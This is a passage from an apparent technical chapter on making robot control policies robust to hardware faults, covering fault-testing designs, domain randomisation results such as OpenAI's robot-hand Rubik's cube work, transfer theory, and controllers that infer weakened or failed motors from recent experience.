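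Factorial designs test combinations of changes in fewer runs. The tester changes about half of the factors in each run, rather than one or two, in a pattern that allows their effects to be separated statistically afterwards. Hwang and colleagues used one to study eight software settings with 64 configurations instead of the full 256, at 120 episodes each. For 11 hardware axes with two levels each, a standard design of 128 configurations can estimate the interaction between every pair, provided that interactions among three or more faults are negligible. This would take 64,000 episodes at 500 per configuration. The levels would have to be mild, because a policy with five severe faults would fail every time, making the runs uninformative.

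### What simulated tests leave out

LIBERO-RIG uses only one simulated arm, and its faults are present from the start of each episode. On a real robot, a bracket can slip halfway through a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared these two timings for camera shifts, using three policies and 1,000 test cases each. All three policies did better when the camera moved mid-task than when it had moved before the start. With mild shifts, X-VLA's success rate fell from 68.2% to 51.7% when the camera moved mid-task, and to 36.0% when it had moved before the start. The robot has often done part of the work before a mid-task shift, so tests with fixed faults may overstate how much a sudden fault lowers success on average. In 84 cases, however, a policy succeeded with the camera moved from the start but failed when it moved mid-task.

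Most real-robot tests of hardware changes involve cameras or bases. Li and colleagues tested a UR5e arm on four tasks, including dropping a lemon into a basket and putting toast into a toaster, with 20 trials per task and condition. They moved the camera's tripod, or moved the table and camera together 8 cm sideways and 6 cm away from the arm, which is equivalent to moving the robot. They recalibrated after each change to measure its true size. Their correction method, which estimates the shifts and undoes them, raised success under shifts by 36.7 points on the real robot and by 25 points under the largest shifts in simulation. The shifts must therefore have greatly reduced the standard policy's success on the real arm, probably more than in simulation, although the tasks differed.

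*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with camera positions that were absent from training. In hanging headphones on a stand, which needs fine alignment, a policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 trials (Wilson interval 7% to 34%) and an improved version in 14 of 30 (30% to 64%). On a laptop lid, a larger target that guides the hand through contact, the improved version succeeded in all 30. How much moving a camera lowers success thus depends heavily on the precision the task needs, which is a good reason to measure the effect on the robot's own tasks.

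## Training on randomised hardware

Once an engineer knows which hardware changes lower a policy's score, the most direct remedy is to train the policy with those changes. Domain randomisation does this in simulation, where the engineer can weaken a motor or tilt a camera just by changing a number. The basic method uses no data from the real robot.

Most of these policies learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a reward. The simulator computes this number at each step to score progress on the task. The engineer first gives each hardware parameter a range, such as 80% to 120% of the nominal value for motor strength. Together the ranges define a probability distribution p over the hardware parameters h. Training then repeats four steps.

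1. The simulator draws one set of hardware parameters from p and keeps it for a whole episode.
2. The policy attempts the task on that hardware. It receives sensor readings but not the parameters.
3. The simulator adds up the reward for the episode.
4. After many such episodes, an optimisation procedure adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average reward.

*Physical AI* is one of several recent overviews that write the goal as a formula. *Physical AI* (2026) gives it, in the notation used here, as

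maximise over π: E[J(π, h)], with h drawn from p,

where E stands for the average over random draws.

An average can hide a disaster. Suppose policy A scores 0.95 on nine robots out of ten and 0.20 on the tenth, while policy B scores 0.80 on all of them. Domain randomisation prefers A, whose average is 0.875. Someone who has to answer for the tenth robot may prefer B, and would train for the worst case instead:

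maximise over π: min J(π, h), over all h in the range.

Worst-case training breaks down if the range includes a broken arm on which the task is impossible, because every policy scores zero there and the minimum no longer distinguishes a good policy from a bad one. Some methods therefore take a middle course. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe EPOpt, which averages scores over only the lowest-scoring fraction of the sampled robots. On the worst fifth of the ten robots, A averages 0.575 and B averages 0.80, so B ranks higher. Another method trains a second network to push the robot off balance while the first learns to resist. He and Xu consider such caution worthwhile when the target hardware is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise think it sacrifices performance needlessly.

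### Origins

Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual form of randomisation in 2017. By He and Xu's account, they trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018 Peng and colleagues extended the idea from g to m, the physical side of the hardware. They randomised mass, friction, damping and delay, and the resulting policy controlled a real arm to push objects without further training.

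Tan and colleagues showed the first clear limit of randomisation in the same year, when randomised dynamics alone did not get a four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. They first had to model its motors more accurately, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

### Ranges that adjust themselves

Setting dozens of randomisation ranges by hand is slow, and a change to the robot can make the work obsolete. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the process in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their robot was a human-like hand with 20 actuated joints. One neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and a policy with memory moved the fingers. Both learned entirely in simulation.

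Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single simulation calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. During training, about half of the simulation runs double as tests. In a test run the algorithm picks one parameter at random, fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range, and draws all the others as usual. It then records how many times in a row the policy succeeds. When 240 results have accumulated for one end of one range, the algorithm averages them and applies a simple rule:

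- With an average of 20 successes or more, it moves that end outwards by 0.02.
- With an average of 10 or fewer, it moves that end inwards by 0.02.
- In between, it leaves the range alone.

It then discards the 240 results and starts collecting again.

For example, the simulated cube has an edge of 57·e^(0.15λ) millimetres, and the algorithm controls the range of λ. Suppose the upper end of that range has reached λ = 0.50, which gives an edge of 61.4 mm. The algorithm runs 240 episodes with cubes of exactly this size, while friction, motor strength and everything else vary. If the policy averages 23 successes, the upper end moves to 0.52, and training then includes cubes of up to 61.6 mm. If it averages 8, the upper end drops to 0.48, or 61.3 mm. If it averages 14, the upper end stays at 0.50.

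By the end of training the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, so λ ran from about −1 to 1. At 0.02 per step, reaching that range takes about 50 widenings at each end, or at least 24,000 test episodes for cube size alone.

The gradual widening also works as a curriculum, because the policy learns to control one simulated hand before it has to control many different ones. To test whether this matters, Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges the algorithm reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch with each set held fixed. They tested all the policies in simulation on a separate, hand-designed distribution. The policy trained with growing ranges reached high scores much sooner than any of the others, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. They suspect that a policy trained from scratch on wide enough ranges would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely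 for the reward to guide it.

One weakness is that the algorithm handles each range separately. It tests one parameter at its extreme while the others take random values, so the policy seldom trains on several extremes at once, such as an old robot with worn pads, a weak motor and a slow data link. If three parameters vary independently, all three lie in the outermost tenth of their ranges in only one episode in a thousand.

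### Results on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials with a real Rubik's cube. The hand had to scramble a solved cube by a fixed sequence, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 successful moves, with 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move, or reached 50 moves.

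The policy from the largest automatic run averaged 26.8 successful moves, compared with 1.8 for the policy trained with hand-set ranges. The policy from the automatic run completed at least half of the scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. The Wilson interval for its success rate is about 6% to 51%, so the often-quoted figure of 20% is rough. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the cameras had to supply the angles as well, the average fell to 12.8 moves and the policy never completed the scramble.

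The difference between 1.8 and 26.8 reflects training time and computing power as well as the ranges. The largest run trained for months, while the policy with hand-set ranges trained for two weeks on about a quarter of the usual computing power. A run with automatically set ranges and the same training time and computing power as the hand-set policy averaged 3.8 moves, better than 1.8 but far below 26.8.

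Turning a block to a requested orientation, up to 50 times in a row, is an easier task and gives a clearer comparison. The table shows the average number of successes over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand. The simulated tests used the manually set ranges for every policy.

| Ranges during training | Training time | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
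| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | longer, at larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | longer, at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-set and large automatic policies had the same training time, computing power and network, so the ranges probably explain most of the difference between 2.7 and 13.3. Among the automatic runs, those with wider ranges also trained longer, so the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

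The hand-set ranges were also out of date. A policy from 2018, whose ranges had been tuned by hand for months, had averaged 18.8 successes on this task. Akkaya and colleagues later extended the rubber on the hand's fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons tight. When they reran the old policy on the modified hand, it averaged 4.0. They presume that the changes to the setup caused the drop. Ranges tuned closely to one robot may thus fail to cover the same robot after its hardware is modified.

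They also put a rubber glove on the hand and tied some of its fingers together, neither of which was part of its training. The best policy still turned and flipped the cube several times, but they did not count successes, so it is unknown how much performance fell. In a simulated experiment with broken joints, the policy's memory helped it partly recover during use.

Randomisation clearly made the vision network usable outside the simulator, though slightly less accurate inside it. Without randomisation, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With it, the average error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

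Training for the cube ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### What later work has achieved

Training soon required less computing power. *DeXtreme* (2022) used a similar algorithm to teach a cheaper four-fingered hand, the Allegro, to reorient a cube. Training took only 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, because the simulator ran thousands of hands in parallel on the same chips that trained the policy. The result is best compared with OpenAI's block task, since the hand only had to turn the cube and did not have to solve it.

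DeXtreme's tests covered three days, with ten trials per day. The real hand averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes in a row with automatic ranges, and 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0 with ranges tuned by hand. The automatic policy did better on all three days, which is stronger evidence than a single session, but it had also trained for nearly twice as long. Results varied widely between trials. On one day, the same policy achieved one success in one trial and 112 in another.

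Much of the randomisation in *DeXtreme* imitates faulty sensors and actuators. The simulator delayed commands and camera readings by random amounts, and added some errors that changed at every step and others that stayed constant for a whole episode. The real vision system sometimes reported a wildly wrong position when the fingers hid the cube, so the simulator also replaced up to 30% of the position readings with random ones. Without this training, a few bad readings could corrupt the policy's memory and disrupt its later actions.

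Randomised simulation has since become routine for walking robots. He and Xu cite ANYmal, a four-legged robot that learned in simulation to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of training and on rough ground in about twenty, and then walked in the real world. They also describe DrEureka, which uses a language model to choose the randomisation ranges. Its choices matched those of human designers, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. The automatic algorithm was still in use in 2026, when *EigenDEXplore* applied it to a simulated Allegro hand to study how such hands explore new movements.

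The evidence behind many of these successes is thin by the standards of the previous section. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, a broader field than randomisation. Only 15 claims came with a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

### Choosing the ranges

A randomisation range that is too narrow may leave out the real robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the real system lies inside the chosen ranges. A range that is too wide can make the policy slow even on an ordinary motor. If a motor may have anywhere from half to double its nominal strength, a policy that can't tell how strong its motor is must move gently enough for a strong one and allow enough time for a weak one.

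Both problems appear in tests on a humanoid robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomisation ranges by how closely the robot kept to a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with an intermediate set. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The best setting was specific to that robot.

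Engineers can measure the hardware instead of guessing its properties. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two strategies on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real machine. Its pendulum weighed 2.0 units and was 1.5 units long, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Rizvi and Tomar varied the number of recorded runs available for estimating weight and length, and the width of the range around the estimate. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

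| Measurement runs | Range in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | everything plausible, including the true values | −749 |
| 5 | the estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | the estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | the estimate only | −337 |

Estimates from ten runs raised the score by more than 400 points, whereas training across a range that contained the true values barely raised it. Once any measurements were available, widening the range around the estimate never helped, and the widest setting lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. The estimates were useful despite being inaccurate. Even after 50 runs, they were still 0.64 from the true values, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

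Rizvi and Tomar stress that this case favoured measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly once they were set. They expect wide ranges to be more useful for real joints, which have friction, backlash and delay that no choice of weight and length can imitate. They cite two earlier studies in which a simulator that could not match reality still produced good policies, one by adapting the simulator to the task and the other by applying random forces. Even on the pendulum, wide ranges helped when the initial guess was far off and nobody had measured anything. The type of policy may also partly explain the poor result for wide ranges. Rizvi and Tomar used soft actor-critic, a standard learning method that normally produces a policy without memory, and such a policy can't infer the pendulum's weight from its recent movements.

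Measuring the real hand also helps. Akkaya and colleagues recorded how the joints of their robot hand responded to a series of commands, corrected the simulator's model of the finger tendons and fitted its parameters to the recordings. The average number of face turns on a simplified Rubik's cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3, with ten trials for each version.

Measurement and randomisation work well together in practice. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring first, then randomising around what is still uncertain while preserving the links between parameters. For example, a heavier arm usually has more inertia, so varying mass and inertia independently would train the policy on unrealistic robots. For a fleet, the measured spread between units gives the randomisation range. For a single robot that will wear, the range has to extend beyond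 today's measurement to include weaker motors and looser gears.

Real trials can also guide the choice of randomisation ranges during training. He and Xu describe SimOpt, which shifts the distribution until simulated movements match recorded ones, and BayRn, which tries different distributions and keeps those whose policies score best on the real robot. BayRn can work with an inaccurate simulator, but the robot must be able to survive the failures of the early policies.

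### When a policy trained this way transfers

A policy that performs best on average across thousands of simulated robots won't necessarily do well on a real one. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derive conditions that guarantee it will. They measure how well it does by the gap between its score on the real hardware and the best possible score there.

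In outline, their proof assumes that the real hardware is one of M equally likely settings and that some policy has a gap of at most c on every one of them. If training succeeds completely, domain randomisation finds the policy with the highest average score, so that policy's average gap is also at most c, and its M gaps add up to at most M·c. No gap can be negative, because no policy can beat C(h). The gap on the real robot is therefore at most M·c, even if all the others are zero.

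Chen, Hu and colleagues show that a policy with a small c exists by constructing one. The policy tries actions whose results differ between the candidate settings, rules out the settings that do not fit the results, and then acts as well as possible for the one that is left. If every pair of settings differs clearly in the effect of at least one action, the total loss hardly grows with the length of the task. If some settings are nearly indistinguishable, the loss grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, so a robot that works 100 times as long loses about a tenth as much per step. They also prove that no policy can do fundamentally better than square-root growth in the hardest cases.

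This argument assumes that the policy has memory. A policy that reacts only to the present state cannot test an action and store the result, so its loss per step may never shrink. The theory supports Akkaya and colleagues' choice of a policy with memory for their robot hand, and gives a reason to doubt randomisation for policies that act on one image at a time.

For parameters that vary continuously, the probability of drawing the exact real value is zero, and M loses its meaning. The bound instead divides c by the probability of drawing hardware close to the real robot. Suppose "close" covers 5% of the range of each parameter. With one parameter, the bound grows by a factor of 20. With three independent parameters, the probability is 0.05³ and the factor is 8,000. Real losses are usually far smaller than this upper limit, but it explains a warning in *Physical AI* that a range containing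 the true value is of little use if training almost never uses values near it.

A robot builder should check the theory's assumptions before relying on it:

- The real hardware must be among the simulated settings, or close to one of them.
- The robot must be able to get from any state to any other in reasonable time. A dropped cube or a fallen humanoid violates this. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is as bad as it gets.
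- The policy must see the true state of the world. The theory therefore covers faults in m, such as weak motors, but not faulty sensors.
- The set of possible actions must be finite. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), on balancing a pole on a cart, notes that all the bounds its authors know of share this restriction, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

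### A whistler that cannot hear

The whistling robot illustrates what happens when the third assumption fails. Suppose its lip opening varies by ±20% from one robot to the next and its microphone is disconnected. The policy then receives only the requested note, so it can learn just one tongue position per note.

The pitch is proportional to the square root of the opening. With the tongue in a fixed position, the robot with the widest lips whistles higher than the one with the narrowest by a factor of sqrt(1.2/0.8) = 1.225. In semitones this is

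12·log₂(1.225) ≈ 3.5.

Moving the tongue multiplies every robot's pitch by the same factor, so it shifts the whole spread up or down without narrowing it. A million more training episodes would leave the spread at 3.5 semitones. (If the effective length of the lips grows with the opening, as described earlier, the spread is about 2.8.)

Training can shift all the robots' pitches up or down but cannot narrow the spread between them, so any robot that whistles in tune does so by chance. With the cavity at its nominal size, the worst robot is 1.9 semitones flat. Training to minimise the worst error would make the cavity 2% smaller than nominal, leaving the two extreme robots about 1.75 semitones off, one flat and the other sharp. Training to minimise the average squared error would make it only 0.7% smaller than nominal, with a typical error of 1.0 semitone.

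In the earlier inequality, C(h) is high for all these robots, since the right tongue position exists for each, but B(h) is low. B(h) would rise if a technician measured each robot's lips to within 5% and the policy received the measurements, which would shrink the spread to 0.9 semitones. It would also rise if someone reconnected the microphone, so that the robot could detect and correct its error.

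### How failure shows

The most common sign of trouble is a high score in simulation followed by a low one on the robot. In the block task, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation, more than the large automatic policy, but only 2.7 on the real hand. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend computing the correlation between simulated and real scores over several policies to check how well simulation predicts real performance. For the six policies in the table above, the correlation is fairly high at 0.67, but the simulated scores were only useful for identifying poor policies, not for choosing the best of the good ones. Four of the six policies scored above 40 in simulation, and their real scores ranged from 2.7 to 32.0.

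An engineer can also check the ranges without training a new policy. The engineer records commands and the resulting movements on the real robot, plays the same commands in the simulator, and measures how far the two movements diverge. Repeating this with many draws from p shows whether the ranges cover the robot. If some simulated robots overshoot the recorded movement and others fall short of it, the real hardware may well lie between them. If every simulated robot reaches the target sooner than the real one did, the ranges are in the wrong place or the simulator is missing something.

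Timid behaviour is harder to spot, because a cautious policy often still completes the task. It shows up in measures such as the time per task or the error in following a commanded speed. Engineers can compare the policy with a second one trained only on nominal hardware. If the randomised policy takes twice as long on the nominal simulator, it has given up that speed for robustness, and the engineer can decide whether narrower randomisation ranges or better measurements would be worth the effort.

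Finally, no range of randomised parameters can cover an effect that the simulator does not model, and cloth is a clear example. He and Xu describe a policy trained with random images and random physics that, on a real arm, succeeded about 90% of the time at its easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging the cloth up. They judge that researchers working with soft materials have gained most by changing what they transfer from simulation, for example a single well-chosen movement instead of a whole policy, and least by randomising more heavily.

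Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover unknown effects with random ones. At the start of each episode they created a neural network with random weights and mixed its output into the commands:

a = (1 − α)·a_policy + α·a_random.

The random network's output depends on the positions of the fingers and the cube, so it distorts the commands consistently, as a sticky tendon might, rather than adding fresh noise at every step. The automatic algorithm increased α, the strength of the distortion, as the policy improved. In simulated tests, random networks worked better than a network trained to be as disruptive as possible. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the random networks.

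Engineers can use data to correct a simulator where they know it is wrong. For ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the textbook model of the motors with a network trained to predict how the real ones respond, and the resulting policies worked immediately on the real robot. In 2025 another group used recordings from a humanoid, the Unitree G1, to learn a correction to the simulator's commands before training it on agile movements. Such corrections fit the robot as it was when the data was recorded. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects that simulators usually omit. Both build up during use, so a policy that passes every test on a new robot can still fail on that robot a year later.

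## Controllers that infer their own hardware from recent experience

A policy's weights stay the same after training, but the hardware keeps changing. A policy with memory can adapt without retraining by comparing the commands it recently sent with the sensor readings that followed. If a certain command used to turn a knee by 5 degrees and now turns it by 2, the motor has probably weakened. The policy can store this in memory and send larger commands. Control engineers call this kind of inference online system identification.

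### What one whistle reveals

Suppose the whistling robot has its microphone again, and damage has widened its lips by an unknown amount. The robot sets its tongue for a note of 1,490 Hz, which needs a cavity of 2.8 cm³, but the microphone picks up 1,565 Hz, 5% sharp. The frequency is proportional to the square root of A/(V·L), so this ratio must be 1.05² ≈ 1.10 times what the robot expected. If the change is in the lips, their opening is about 10% too large. Enlarging the cavity by about 10%, to 3.09 cm³, brings the note back to 1,490 Hz.

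A simple feedback loop could also use the sound to correct the pitch, but every new note would start sharp. A robot that remembers the error can enlarge the cavity before it whistles the next note.

An error on one note doesn't always show how to correct the others, though. Suppose the lips are fine and a swelling takes up 0.26 cm³ of the cavity. At 2.8 cm³, this also makes the note 5% sharp. A lower note of 1,054 Hz needs a cavity of 5.6 cm³, where the same swelling raises the pitch by only 2.4%. A robot that attributed the first error to its lips would add 10% to the cavity for the lower note and whistle it 2.7% flat. It can tell the two faults apart after hearing both notes if its memory is long enough to hold both.

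How much experience a robot needs depends on how much it moves. Suppose a motor turns its joint by k times the commanded movement a, and the sensor adds an independent random error of typical size σ to each measurement. The least-squares estimate of k from n such movements then has a typical error of

σ / (|a|·√n).

With a sensor error of 0.5 degrees and movements of 5 degrees, a controller can measure k to within 0.05 in four steps, which take 0.08 seconds at 50 commands per second. With movements of 0.5 degrees, the same accuracy takes 400 steps, or 8 seconds. If the joint never moves, the controller cannot measure k.

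### Copying a teacher that knows the hardware

Engineers train a network in simulation to make this inference rather than programming it by hand. One common design uses privileged information, which means facts known in simulation that the policy won't be given in use, such as which motor is broken. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, in two stages.

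1. An encoder network compresses 17 simulated facts, including payload, ground friction and motor strength, into a list of eight numbers called z. The walking policy receives z along with the readings from its joints, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. This pair is the teacher.
2. A student network receives only the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second of walking, and learns to predict z. The simulator supplies the right answer each time, and training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the true z.

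On the real robot, the student's prediction replaces z, and the walking policy is unchanged. The student updates its prediction 10 times per second, while the policy sends commands 100 times per second. In a common variant, the student learns to copy the teacher's commands instead of predicting z.

Kumar and colleagues had the student predict z rather than the 17 facts because some of those facts affect the robot's movement in the same way, as with the wide lips and the small cavity. Half a second of walking isn't enough to tell them apart, and the policy works without that distinction.

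They let the simulated robot walk using the student's guesses of z, which were random at first, and trained the student on those recordings paired with the true z. A teacher given the true z walks smoothly, so its recordings contain hardly any stumbles. A student trained only on them would have few examples to draw on when one of its own bad guesses made the robot trip.

The real A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles, although training had included no stairs and no ground that gave way. These trials tested terrain, and motor strength varied only between 90% and 110% in training, so the results are not evidence that the robot could walk with a dead motor.

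This design has a weakness when faults look alike in ordinary walking and can be distinguished only after a particular movement. The teacher is given the fault's identity, so it gets no reward for making that movement, and the student has no example of it to copy.

### Memory trained only by reward

The alternative is to train a single policy with memory across many simulated bodies, without a teacher. The reward covers the whole episode, so a movement that slightly lowers reward at first can raise the total if it reveals something useful. Akkaya and colleagues trained their robot hand this way. Its policy was a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each reading.

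To find out what these numbers contained, Akkaya and colleagues trained small separate networks to predict from them whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were hardly better than chance at the start of an episode but over 80% correct within ten seconds of handling. Predictions about the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60%. The researchers suspect that mass matters less for the policy, which turns the Rubik's cube slowly and deliberately.

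Akkaya and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. Without any disturbance, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4 as the policy adapted to its cube. In other trials, they made a sudden change after the tenth flip and another after the thirtieth. Erasing the policy's memory slowed the next flips but caused almost no failures, because the cube was already well placed in the hand. Resampling the physical parameters while keeping the memory caused more failures. They think the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old parameters. If so, outdated information was more harmful than having no information.

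The change most relevant to damaged hardware was disabling a random joint. The failure rate jumped, then declined over the following flips as the policy adjusted. It stayed above the rate in trials where a joint had been broken from the start, which in turn stayed slightly above the rate for an intact hand.

Akkaya and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. The policy's memory may have settled on an intact hand and become harder to change. Or the policy may have had less time to adapt, since it gets at least ten more flips of experience with a broken joint when the joint is broken from the start.

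Selection may also contribute. If some joints are much harder to do without, most trials in which one of these broke at the start will have ended before the tenth flip, leaving the easier cases. When the joint breaks after the tenth flip, the hard cases are all still there. As hard cases drop out, the failure rate would fall even for a policy that learned nothing. Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in their timing results by counting only trials that reached 50 flips. With a joint broken from the start, those times still improved throughout the trial, so at least part of the adjustment is real learning. Wiping the memory when the joint breaks would be a useful further test. If failures then became rarer, the old memory must have been harmful.

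### LocoFormer

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy to walk in almost any robot body. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, masses, motor gains and joint limits. The policy gets no description of the body it controls, so it has to work out the body's properties by moving.

The controller is a transformer, a network that can draw on individual moments from its past without compressing them all into one running summary. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, it can use information from up to 896 steps back. At 50 commands per second, that is about 18 seconds, compared with half a second in RMA.

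The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. In training, each simulated robot gets a random amount of practice time, during which it can fall and restart as often as necessary, and its memory carries over to a final attempt. The reward covers both the practice and the final attempt, so the policy benefits from learning from its falls.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten existing robots not used in training, with 1,000 environments per robot, rough ground and stronger randomisation. The score is the average distance travelled towards a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1. The table also lists the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, which was the hardest of the ten for LocoFormer on the first attempt.

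| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Transformer with a body description and a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network, same training as LocoFormer | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Zero-shot means that the policy had no further training on the new robot and, here, no practice either. LocoFormer's zero-shot score came close to those of the specialists, each trained on the robot it controlled. The recurrent network had the same training as LocoFormer, so its low score must come from the type of network. It is less clear how much the length of the memory matters by itself, because the table has no version of LocoFormer that differs only in having a shorter memory. The transformer with a 64-step memory (about 1.3 seconds) was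 given the shape of its body and still did worse than LocoFormer, which suggests that long experience was worth more than an accurate description.

In a separate simulated test, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of the randomised parameters. Longer practice kept robots of all four body types upright for longer.

They then ran the policy on real robots and interfered with the hardware:

- They locked one knee of a walking Go2, a four-legged robot. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and walked again after two to three seconds.
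- They locked the wheels of a rolling Go2-W, the wheeled version. It changed to stepping, and went back to rolling when they released the wheels.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place for seven to eight seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward on the stumps.
- They ran the policy on a two-legged body with no ankle motors. It fell in the first trial and walked steadily in the third, with the memory of its falls still in place.

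Liu and colleagues give no trial counts for any of these tests. The tests show that the policy can recover from such changes, but not how often it does. Some of the changes were also more familiar to the policy than others. Training included no three-legged robots, but it varied joint limits widely, and a locked knee is an extreme joint limit.

Generality was expensive. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist for one robot.

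### Walking with failed motors

Several groups in 2026 worked on the narrower problem of controlling a known robot, usually with four legs, whose motors weaken, die or jam. All trained their controllers in simulation and used fault data from the simulator as a training signal. Their methods differ mainly in what the network has to infer.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate physical quantities, such as each joint's range and the trunk's mass, and passes these estimates to the walking policy. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a Go2 carrying an arm, and its network outputs the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) estimates each joint's remaining strength on a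 scale from 0 to 1.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to identify which of four conditions the robot is in and switch on the expert network for that condition. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026), the network learns its own representation of the robot's condition. During training, a second network, called the critic, judges the policy's actions with access to the true faults. The policy learns to reproduce the critic's internal summary from its own recent readings.

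| Work | Experience behind the estimate | Faults in training | Tests on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ai and colleagues | 20 steps (0.4 s) | restricted joints, changed trunk mass | locked leg, 5 kg load |
| Zhong and colleagues | 5 steps (0.1 s) | one weak or dead motor | 180 counted trials |
| Gravina and colleagues | 3 steps (0.06 s) | one weak or dead motor | dead knee motor on flat ground, no counts |
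| Zhang and colleagues | 10 steps | up to eight weakened joints | none |
| Turrisi and colleagues | a short stack of readings | one leg or both hind legs off | both conditions, no counts |

Most of these histories are far shorter than LocoFormer's. Gravina and colleagues compared several lengths on Kyon, a simulated 68-kilogram robot. Adding a second reading improved results the most, and further readings helped little. Li, Ai and colleagues found that their estimates of joint range and mass improved up to about 50 steps, or one second, and chose 20 as a compromise. The formula for the motor's strength suggests why the useful length differs. When a leg motor fails under a heavy robot, the joint deviates from its command immediately, whereas a restricted joint moves normally until the leg reaches the limit.

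Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that training with faults is not enough by itself. They trained two policies on the same weakened joints, only one of which used an estimate of joint strength. For a simulated Go2 on flat ground, the average total reward was 12.4 after training only on healthy joints, 18.2 after training with faults, and 36.1 with the estimate as well. In a task where an arm stacks cubes, the corresponding success rates were 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4%. The policy without the estimate also lacked the ten-step history, so the experiment shows that inferring the fault from experience helps, but not that an explicit estimate of joint strength works better than a memory without one.

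They simulated faults in the legged robots by scaling down the movement away from a default posture rather than the torque. At zero strength, the motor holds the joint at its default angle, which simulates a locked joint rather than a dead motor.

Two other groups compared named estimates with direct use of memory. Li, Ai and colleagues found in simulation that their two-part design did substantially better than a policy that turned history straight into actions. Kumar and colleagues had similarly reported in 2021 that policies that took in the history directly produced unnatural gaits and performed poorly. LocoFormer also turns history straight into actions, but with a far longer memory and far more training. The two-part design looks better for a single robot with a short list of expected faults, and a technician can read its estimates. LocoFormer's approach makes more sense when nobody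 can list the changes in advance.

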